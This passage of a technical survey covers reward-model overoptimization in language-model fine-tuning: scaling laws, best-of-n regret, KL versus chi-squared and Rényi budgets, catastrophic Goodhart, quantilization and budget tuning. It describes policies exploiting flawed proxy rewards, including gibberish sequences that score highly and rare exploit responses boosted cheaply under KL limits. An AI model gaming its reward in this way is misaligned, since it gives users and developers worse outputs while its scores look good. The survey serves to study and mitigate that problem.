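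Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using data up to 1,000 draws, or 6 nats, then predicted the results up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats. The RL formula cannot be right near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

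The decline rules out the Gaussian model with independent error as a full explanation. Gao and colleagues think that ordinary noise in the proxy explains why the gold reward initially rises more slowly than the proxy reward. They attribute most of the later decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to prefer length, and optimization then produces answers far too long to be useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion. It finds that reward models have light-tailed scores and proves that independent, light-tailed errors cannot cause overoptimization. It therefore suggests that the error and the true reward are dependent, perhaps because responses with very large errors have features that people dislike.

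With larger proxy models, the true reward began to decline at a higher KL. Under RL, *a* stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while *b* fell. The peak KL depends exponentially on *a/b*, so a modest fall in *b* can increase it greatly. If *a/b* rises from 2 to 3, for example, the peak KL becomes 7.4 times as large. More preference data also helped, though less predictably.

Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher gold score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

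RL needed more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n. These results do not contradict the fooled-proxy example, because the policy PPO produces is not the exponential tilt.

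The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the method returned the correct answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it returned an answer about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it returned a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

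Retraining the proxy during RL could delay the decline. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a new reward model. If the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gold gain increases by b·d·log k. The peak gold gain is then k times as large and occurs at k² times the KL. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because each round becomes too short for the formula to apply.

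The experiments do not capture any mismatch between the gold model's scores and what people want, and the gold and proxy models had the same architecture. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not do.

### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate proxy score to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL regularisation. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell.

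Many runs with weak regularisation performed best after only a quarter of the training data. After that, KL kept rising while the win rate fell. Training time and divergence increased together in these runs, so ordinary overfitting to the comparisons may be part of the cause.

The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but do not show which formula describes it.

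Unlike in the 2022 results, policy size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. This is probably because the policy also serves as the reward model in these methods, and larger reward models helped in the earlier experiments too.

A trained policy implies a reward for each response, proportional to its log-ratio. This reward can be tested as a reward model usually is, by how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between this accuracy and the win rate. Penalising length did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse.

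### How much error best-of-n can tolerate

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how badly best-of-n can perform when its proxy is flawed. It measures performance by regret, which is how far a method's expected true reward falls below that of a good comparison policy. It measures the proxy's quality by its root-mean-square error ε under the reference policy.

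Their argument starts from a general bound. For any policy π,

average error under π ≤ ε · √(average density ratio under π)

where the error is taken without its sign. For best-of-n, the density ratio never exceeds n, so the average error is at most ε√n. In the fooled-proxy example, ε is 0.11. The average density ratio is about 13 for best-of-26 and 440 for the tilt with the same KL, so the bounds on the average error are 0.40 and 2.31. The actual average errors are 0.03 and 2.29. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can be identical for two policies with very different exposure to rare errors.

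For best-of-n, the regret is at most of the order of

C/n + ε√n

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here C is the comparison policy's own average density ratio, so it measures how rarely the reference policy produces the responses that the comparison policy favours. The first term shrinks as more draws make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second grows as more draws turn up responses that the proxy overrates. With the best choice of n, the regret is of the order of ε^(2/3) for a fixed C. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n can guarantee better, although other methods can achieve a regret of order ε, which is the best possible. If ε is 0.01, the two rates are about 0.046 and 0.01.

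Best-of-n achieves the better rate under a stricter condition, that the comparison policy makes no response more than a moderate number of times as likely as the reference policy does. This often holds for pass/fail tasks. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, restricting it to correct answers makes each correct answer five times as likely. For long, open-ended answers, the maximum density ratio can be very large even when the average is small.

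These are worst-case results, so a particular proxy may do much less damage. But Huang and colleagues observed the predicted pattern on a set of school mathematics problems, where the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. They also propose a sampler based on a different divergence, whose guarantee does not weaken as the number of draws grows.

### Regret measured by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring win rate instead of expected reward. They define the proxy's error as the chance that it disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference responses is better, counting a tie in only one of the two rankings as half a disagreement. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n then has the lowest regret that any sampling method can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. They think this partly explains why such a simple method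 works well in practice.

The two results do not conflict, because win rate counts a terrible response and a slightly inferior one equally, as one loss each. In the fooled-proxy example, the tilt at 2.3 nats still wins 68% of comparisons on true reward, although its average true reward is barely above the reference policy's. Best-of-26 wins 96%. Win rate is a reasonable measure if the worst responses are merely poor, but if a few of them could do serious harm, expected reward is the better measure and the less favourable result is the relevant one.

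The true reward from best-of-n still declines at large n in this setting, because the error term in Sriraman and Block's bound grows roughly in proportion to n. To fix this, they draw N responses, rank them by proxy score, and return one at random from the top N/M. The fraction 1/M stays fixed as N grows, so extra draws never make a response more than about M times as likely as it was in a single draw.

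With M = 26 in the fooled-proxy example, the true gain settles at about 2.15 as the number of draws N increases, and the fooling response makes up only 0.3% of the output. For large N, the policy is the same as accepting any response above a fixed threshold, so its KL is log 26, or 3.3 nats. That is about one nat more than best-of-26, though the extra divergence is harmless in this example. The tilt would use the same KL more efficiently and earn a much higher proxy reward, but this would harm the true reward.

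### What smoothing changes

Soft best-of-n, which picks among the draws at random but favours high scores, is another way to limit the damage. A parameter β sets how strongly it favours them. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* compares upper bounds on the regret of the soft and ordinary versions, using quantiles between 0 and 1 as rewards. The bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the largest error the proxy makes on any response. The bound for the soft version depends instead on a quantity that lies between the average and largest errors and is closer to the average when β is small. It also has an additional term, log(C_v)/β, where C_v is one over the reference probability of the truly best responses.

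Smoothing therefore improves the bound when the proxy has a few very large errors, and worsens it when the proxy is accurate. But the bounds can be too loose to show which method performs better. Both bounds contain a factor of at least one over the square root of the reference probability of the response the proxy scores highest. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the factor is at least 100, and the bound is below the maximum regret of 1 only if the relevant error is below 0.01.

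The paper's experiment agrees with the general pattern. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and another language model judged the answers. More draws improved the harmlessness score with a strong reward model, but with a weak one the best-of-n score fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. The scores with the weak model all stayed near 0.5, so smoothing prevented only a small loss and did not make the weak model a useful proxy.

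To test larger errors, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single post and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward among the highest-scoring ones. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. In a second experiment, they trained small proxy models on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. Where overoptimization appeared, choosing β well kept the true reward at its peak. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was β = 0, which gives the reference policy. Finding the right β required some measurements of the true reward.

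The scale used for smoothing also matters. Both papers first convert scores to quantiles. Tilting by quantile makes a response at most β/(1 − exp(−β)) times as likely, which is about β when β is large. The fooling response, with its proxy reward of 6, would therefore gain no more than any other response at the top of the ranking. With raw scores and β = 1.5, soft best-of-n would instead approach the ordinary tilt as n grows and end up returning the fooling response 21% of the time.

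## When does a KL budget fail to contain the policy, and do other divergences do better?

A KL budget limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, so it restrains a policy's typical responses much more than its rare ones. With a budget of 1 nat, a policy can raise the probability of a response from one in a million under the reference policy to almost one in ten. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, such changes can bring unlimited proxy gain for almost no divergence. Budgets that limit the density ratio more directly prevent both problems, but they also hold back good rare responses.

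### How far K nats can raise a rare output

Take any set of responses, for example all those that contain dangerous instructions. Let p be the set's total probability under the reference policy and q its probability under the new one. By the data processing inequality, recording only whether a response belongs to the set cannot increase the divergence, so

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K

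The left side is the minimum divergence needed to raise a pass rate from p to q. A policy again reaches equality by multiplying the probabilities of responses in the set by one factor and those of all other responses by another. The table shows the largest possible q for three budgets. The last column is for best-of-400, whose KL is about 5 nats, when the set contains the highest-scoring responses.

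| Reference probability | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | Best-of-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 33% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 0.00004% |

Best-of-n can never raise the set above np, because its density ratio never exceeds n. Under a KL budget, rarity gives much less protection. The left side of the inequality is at least q · log(1/p) − log 2, so

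q ≤ (K + 0.69)/log(1/p)

The limit falls only with the logarithm of the rarity. Making a response a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the 1-nat limit from 9.5% to 5.9%.

The tilt comes near these limits only if the proxy strongly favours the rare responses. If all other responses had the same score, a one-in-a-million response would need to score 11.6/β higher to reach a probability of 9.5%. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 (β = 10), that is 1.16 points.

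A budget on the average KL over prompts is weaker still. A policy can always give a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy on one prompt in a hundred, and this adds only 0.14 nats to its average KL.

### Unlimited gain for almost no divergence

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can exploit this weakness to raise its average score as far as it likes. The construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* has three steps:

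1. Choose a target c and a threshold t larger than c.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all responses that score above t by a common factor, so that together they have probability c/t.
3. Scale down all other responses by a common factor, so that the total is 1.

The boosted responses each score more than t, so they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the expected reward. The other responses keep their relative probabilities and lose only a share c/t of the total, so for large t the proxy gain is at least about c. The divergence is at most about

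(c/t) · log[1/P(r > t)]

where P is the probability under the reference policy. For an exponential tail, log(1/P) equals t, and the cost is c nats, or about one nat per unit of gain. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so that its mean is 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives these policies:

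| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL (nats) | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 14.85 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 14.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.00 |

If c also grows with the threshold t, but more slowly (as √t, for example), the gain grows without bound while the KL still tends to zero. The paper proves that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. It also shows that a language model could carry them out one token at a time if the reward depends only on the finished text.

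### What the true reward does meanwhile

The last policy in the table leaves all but one response in 100,000 unchanged, so users would hardly notice a difference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot stay above the reference policy's level as the KL tends to zero. The proxy reward can then go to infinity while the true reward does not improve, which is the outcome the paper's title refers to. The true reward could even fall if the boosted responses are bad enough.

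With a heavy-tailed proxy, there is no best policy under either a KL penalty or a KL cap, because another policy always scores higher. The result of training then depends on the path it takes. For a fixed cap, the paper argues informally that the true gain would probably be close to zero. The argument is based on a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits add a lot of proxy reward for little divergence, so the policy gets the most proxy reward by shifting divergence from quality to exploits.

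With light-tailed errors, the average true reward can grow without limit as the penalty coefficient goes to zero. This theorem requires that the error be independent of the true reward, that the true reward have no upper limit, and that both have tails light enough for a best policy to exist at every coefficient. As before, the result relies on the tilt reweighting the error and the true reward separately.

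Independence does much of the work here. One might hope that it would be enough for the proxy to be right on average at every level of true reward, but the paper has a counterexample. The true reward is a standard Gaussian. The error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Their average true reward tends to 1 as the score rises, although the true reward itself has no maximum. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the conclusion is the same.)

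### The tails of actual reward models

The proxy gain of a language model with a length limit is always finite. In practice, the important comparison is between an extreme score and log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of the response that earns it. Giving a very rare response a small probability α raises the expected proxy score by α times the response's score advantage and raises the KL divergence by roughly α · log(1/p) nats.

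*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a less realistic reference policy than Llama 7B-chat.

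Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the paper also reports a search for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence scored only a few points above Llama's average, and Llama would produce it with probability e^(−1,340). A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points. That is about 0.002 points per nat, far less than the policy could gain by favoring ordinary good answers.

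This is reassuring about these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely for such reward models, while ordinary overoptimization remains common. The risk may be greater for other rewards. The paper mentions trading profits, which are heavy-tailed in reality, and notes that clipping them to a fixed range would teach an agent to ignore very large losses.

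### Budgets based on the density ratio

Other divergences penalise large density ratios ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y) more heavily than KL does. Each budget in the table has a different best policy, found by multiplying the reference probabilities by the weight in the last column and normalising.

| Budget | What it limits | Weight in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Average of log ρ under π | exp(βr) |
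| Chi-squared | Average of ρ under π, minus 1 | r − t, or 0 if r is below t |
| Rényi, order α > 1 | log of the average of ρ^(α−1) under π, divided by α − 1 | (r − t)^(1/(α−1)), or 0 if r is below t |
| Density-ratio cap | Largest ρ | 1 above a threshold t, 0 below |

The threshold t depends on the budget. Zhang and colleagues derive the Rényi policy, which connects the policies for the other divergences. The Rényi divergence of order α tends to KL as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and tends to the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. For large α, the exponent 1/(α − 1) is close to zero, so the policy reweights all responses above the threshold almost equally.

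Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give a formula that explains the different weights. Let the penalty be 1/β times the average of f(ρ) under the reference policy, for some convex function f. At the optimum, every response that keeps a positive probability satisfies

r(y) − f′(ρ(y))/β = λ

with the same constant λ. If two responses had different values, moving probability towards the one with the higher value would improve the objective.

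For KL, f′ is log ρ + 1, so doubling a response's probability always takes an extra 0.69/β of reward, whether the response is already twice or a million times as likely as before. For chi-squared, f′ is 2(ρ − 1), so going from 100 to 200 times as likely takes an extra 200/β of reward.

### Chi-squared budgets

The largest gain within a chi-squared budget follows from one inequality. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy, the proxy gain is the reference average of (ρ − 1)(r − μ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such an average to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

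proxy gain ≤ σ√χ²

This bound also holds for heavy tails, as long as the variance is finite. In the example with tail probability 1/t³, σ is 0.87, so a chi-squared budget of 1 allows a gain of at most 0.87. The policies in the earlier table far exceed that budget, with chi-squared divergences from 10,000 to 100 million.

A policy attains the bound if the linear weight is positive for every response. For a Gaussian reward, the weight would be negative for the lowest scores, so the best policy sets their probability to zero and gains less than the bound. Mroueh shows that best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 1.29 for n = 4. The bound for this budget is 1.13σ, the best policy gains 1.04σ, and best-of-4 gains 1.03σ. Best-of-4 is closer to the best policy under a chi-squared budget than under a KL budget, where it achieves 91% of the maximum gain.

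Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for chi-squared on other grounds in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so it is accurate only where the reference policy supplied enough data. The average density ratio in the previous section's bound on the proxy's average error equals 1 + χ², so a chi-squared penalty accounts for how large that error could be, whereas a KL penalty does not.

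Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO treats log ρ, times a coefficient, as the reward that a policy implies. χPO adds a term proportional to ρ, which corresponds to a mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties. The KL part is needed because chi-squared alone can give responses with different low rewards the same probability of exactly zero, and then their rewards can't be worked out from their probabilities.

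The amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for methods without such caution it depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. Huang and colleagues conclude that some overoptimization comes from algorithms using their data poorly, and that collecting more data alone would not fix it. χPO's guarantee assumes that a numerical reward underlies people's preferences, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee without that assumption.

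Wu and colleagues also tested a mixed penalty in simulations with ten possible actions. Training came closer to the optimum with the mixed penalty than with KL. But they measured each run against its own penalised objective, so the result concerns speed of learning and does not show that the mixed penalty leads to higher true reward.

### Density caps and quantilization

The strictest budget in the table lets no response become more than c times as likely as under the reference policy. The policy with the highest expected reward makes the best response c times as likely, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. It therefore keeps the top 1/c of the reference policy's outputs, in their original proportions, and discards the rest.

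For a Gaussian reward and c = 4, this policy gains 1.27σ. Best-of-4 obeys the same cap but gains only 1.03σ, because it makes responses a full 4 times as likely only at the very top of the reward distribution. A response at the 75th percentile becomes just 1.7 times as likely. But best-of-4 has a lower KL, at 0.64 nats compared with 1.39 for the cut-off policy.

Jessica Taylor proposed the cut-off policy as a safer alternative to maximisation and named it quantilization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarised the main guarantee in its announcement *New paper* (2015). An agent that picks at random from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution. This follows from the cap and holds even if the costs are unknown, as long as they are never negative. No other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected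 proxy reward.

A KL budget gives no such guarantee. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in a billion attempts, and the disaster does a billion units of harm, so the expected harm per attempt is 1. If the new policy can make any outcome at most 10 times as likely as the reference policy does, the expected harm is at most 10. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the expected harm could reach 59 million.

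*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when quantilization's guarantee applies. It models the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part that averages at least −k over human demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer that keeps the top share q of demonstrated actions, ranked by proxy reward, earns at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q, and no strategy can guarantee more. If the hidden part has no upper limit, quantilization guarantees nothing, but imitating the demonstrations still gives a guarantee.

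Carey also tried the method on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately faulty rewards. In all three, RL on the proxy found a degenerate strategy and earned less true reward than quantilizers did. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, and it needed the top 1% of demonstrations to do it. On the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy the theorem describes.

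The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference policy is. If it is dangerous one time in a thousand, a cap of 100 permits danger one time in ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk. It adds that tightening the selection seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

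Keeping the top 1/c of outputs means accepting only scores above a threshold. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the reference policy's level as this threshold rises. A very loose cap therefore gives almost no true gain, although a moderate one gives some.

Caps also multiply over successive choices. A cap of 2 on each token allows a 100-token response to become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so a developer who wants the guarantee for whole responses has to apply the cap to whole responses. MIRI notes a related weakness in ordinary quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

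### Training with Rényi penalties

A Rényi budget of order α keeps the expected reward finite whenever the reference average of |r|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. For the tail 1/t³, that requires α above 1.5. Zhang and colleagues give a more precise bound for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), in which the gain grows at most like the budget to the power 1/θ, even when θ is below 1. Their bound contains a constant that does not vanish when the budget is zero, so it is of little use for small budgets.

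They also tested Rényi penalties in training by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small reward model, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes, so a score of 2 becomes 256 at the eighth power.

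With the stretched scores and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward mostly kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward generally rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of stretching them gave the same pattern.

A second experiment used a reward model's own flaws. It passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, without the prompt, so training could find meaningless sequences that happened to score highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Heavy tails can therefore appear during training even if scores on ordinary text look Gaussian. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both the training reward and the separate model's score rose and stabilised.

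The experiments do not separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. The penalty coefficient was 1 in every run, and any policy's Rényi divergence is at least as large as its KL divergence, so the same coefficient restrained the policy at least as much under Rényi as under KL, and possibly far more. A KL run with a larger coefficient might also have avoided the collapse. Stretching the scores while leaving the coefficient at 1 weakened the KL penalty further.

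### What stricter budgets cost

We can compare the budgets by setting each one to the divergence of best-of-400 from the reference policy, as calculated with that budget's own measure. The table shows the most that any policy within each budget could achieve in three separate cases: the gain for a Gaussian reward, the pass rate on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts, and the probability of a one-in-a-million output.

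| Budget | Size | Gaussian gain | Hard problem solved | One-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.0 nats | 3.16σ | 80% | 41% |
| Chi-squared | 199 | 2.98σ | 45% | 1.4% |
| Density-ratio cap | 400 | 3.10σ | 40% | 0.04% |
| Best-of-400 itself | – | 2.97σ | 33% | 0.04% |

For the Gaussian reward, the stricter budgets reduce the gain only slightly. The gain is 6% lower under chi-squared than under KL, and 2% lower under the cap, although the policy that uses the full cap has a KL of 6.0 nats instead of 5.0. The reduction is much larger when success is rare. On the hard problem, the cap halves the pass rate, because no divergence can distinguish a rare correct proof from a rare exploit. A strict budget is therefore a good choice when the highest proxy scores are suspect, but it needlessly limits the gain when a reliable checker assigns those scores.

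Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose the budget separately for each prompt. Their method extends soft best-of-n by letting the weights range from exponential in the reward, as under KL, to linear, as under chi-squared. Their analysis favours exponential weights where high scores are rare, because these are needed to find the few good responses, and linear weights where many responses score near the maximum. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it does not involve the unbounded extremes behind catastrophic Goodhart.

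Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three small language models and four reward models. As N rose to 1,024, accuracy under best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically peaked and then declined. The linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early, and the adaptive rule reached a higher peak than the linear one. The adaptive rule depends on an estimate of the tail, which they describe as noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

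The early plateau may overstate how much a chi-squared budget limits reward gains. The paper's linear rule weights each response in proportion to its reward, without subtracting a threshold. If the average reward is 0.5, no response can become more than twice as likely, however many draws the method uses. The exact chi-squared policy subtracts a threshold that rises with the budget, so it can keep concentrating on the best responses.

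## How should a divergence budget be chosen and read?

Developers cannot yet calculate the right budget from theory. The closest thing to a general rule is that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, so ten times as much data justifies at most about 2.3 more nats. To find the point where true reward stops rising, developers need true labels, preferably on the responses that the optimised policy will favour.

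### What a number of nats means

For best-of-n, a number of nats translates into a number of draws. The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be turned round to give

n ≈ exp(K + 1) − 1

A budget of 1 nat allows about as much selection as taking the best of 6 responses, and 3 nats allow about as much as taking the best of 54. At 6 nats or more, the −1 in the divergence formula no longer matters. If responses repeat or tie, the formula overstates the divergence, so the same budget K allows a larger n.

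The conversion from KL to an equivalent n does not carry over to RL. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward peaked at a higher KL under PPO than under best-of-n, so a budget tuned on best-of-n would have stopped PPO too early. The summarisation policy that Stiennon and colleagues sampled at 250 nats would correspond to the best of about 10¹⁰⁹ draws, a figure that does not measure how hard training had optimised the reward. The conversion can also understate optimisation, because RL can make a response more than n times as likely and best-of-n cannot.

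### A cap or a penalty

If a developer doubles every reward but keeps the penalty coefficient fixed, the best policy's tilt becomes twice as strong. In the three-response example with a coefficient of 1, its KL rises from 0.323 to 0.915 nats. With a KL cap of 0.323 nats instead, doubling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. Two reward models can rank responses identically and still differ in scale, so a coefficient that worked with one may be far too weak or too strong with the other.

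A cap's weakness is that the optimal policy uses all of it, however little reward the last nats add. If the reward is a response's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1, the optimal policy at 5 nats is within about 0.0025 of the maximum, but a cap of 10 nats allows twice the divergence to gain part of that 0.0025. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05 instead of a cap, the optimal policy would diverge by 2 nats.

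Many developers combine the two by setting a target KL and letting a controller adjust the coefficient, as Ziegler and colleagues did. *ClaHF* (2026), a method for training text classifiers, adjusts the coefficient according to the relative gap between measured and target KL, and keeps it between a fixed minimum and maximum. The target is not a hard cap, because once the coefficient reaches its maximum, the controller can't raise it further to keep the KL from exceeding the target.

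A developer who wants to loosen the limit during training can lower the KL penalty coefficient or replace the reference policy with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two methods. Some runs reset the reference at the start of each stage, while others kept the original reference and divided the coefficient by the stage number. The two methods would produce the same policies if every stage converged, because successive tilts add up. In the experiments, the falling coefficient did better than a fixed one but worse than the resets. The paper attributes the resets' advantage to their holding the policy near the good region found in the previous stage, which a weaker penalty towards the original model does not do. Each reset restarts the KL count, so a figure in nats is meaningless unless the reference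 is named.

### How the budget should grow with preference data

Aouad and colleagues asked how large a budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of a large pool of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy does not depend on them. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. The dataset's designers choose M pairs of responses for people to compare, without knowing the rewards or the future prompts. The new policy uses the comparisons to choose an admissible response. When p is small, few of the compared responses are relevant to any one prompt, so p describes how well the data generalise.

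Whatever proxy one fits to the comparisons, the true gain is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

There are two upper bounds here, and the smaller one applies. The first, σ√(2K), is the usual limit for Gaussian rewards.

The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Choosing any other response gives no expected gain, because the data contain no information about it. The gain must therefore come from responses that are both compared and admissible, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even a policy that always chose the best of them would gain no more than the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Noisy labels don't loosen this bound, because they also cover only the compared responses.

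To show that the bounds are nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. The policy takes a random subset of about exp(K) admissible responses from this group and returns the highest-ranked. Its gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) as both terms in the minimum grow. Because √M replaces M, the data limit in nats is about half that in the upper bound, and the two gains differ by a factor of about √2.

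For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data limit is 13.3 nats in the upper bound and 6.7 nats in the construction. For p = 0.01, these limits fall to 8.7 and 2.0 nats. Because nobody knows p for a real model, the result can show how fast the limit grows with the number of comparisons but can't be used to set a budget.

In the theorem, the true gain levels off once the data run out, but it does not fall, even if the budget is too large. The proxy in the construction is each response's expected true reward given the labels, so maximising it can never lower the average true reward. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log M risks overoptimization, but that risk comes from errors in real reward models, which the theorem leaves out.

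Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192, and fitted this peak with several functions of M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M itself 57%. The fit was similar when they replaced best-of-n with an approximate exponential tilt. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, √log M still explained about 95% to 96%.

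Slow growth with M is well supported, but its exact form is less certain. Over the whole range, √log M rises by only 40%, and each fit had two free constants and ten data points. For the smallest proxy, the tests could not distinguish √log M from log M, though they favoured √log M for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The number of prompts also grew with M, from 2 in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

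The experiments fitted the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred. For Gaussian rewards, a gain of h standard deviations takes at least h²/2 nats, so a peak that grows like √log M needs a budget that grows at least like log M. The fits do not establish how quickly a larger budget becomes harmful. The experiments also used no human labels or RL training. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side, whereas the model's reward distribution is symmetric.

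### Finding the peak with true labels

A more direct approach is to obtain true labels for some responses and see where the true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, one labelled set can serve for every n. HedgeTune, the 2025 method of Khalaf and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Score a set of reference responses with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u.
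3. Weight each response by n·u^(n−1), which is how much more likely best-of-n makes it, and find the n at which the weighted average of the true reward stops rising.

Changing n changes only the weights, so the search needs no new responses. The same procedure sets the strength of soft best-of-n or the mean of Best-of-Poisson. HedgeTune finds the peak of the true reward by solving for the point where the slope is zero. This can pick the wrong point if the true reward has more than one peak, so computing the whole curve is safer.

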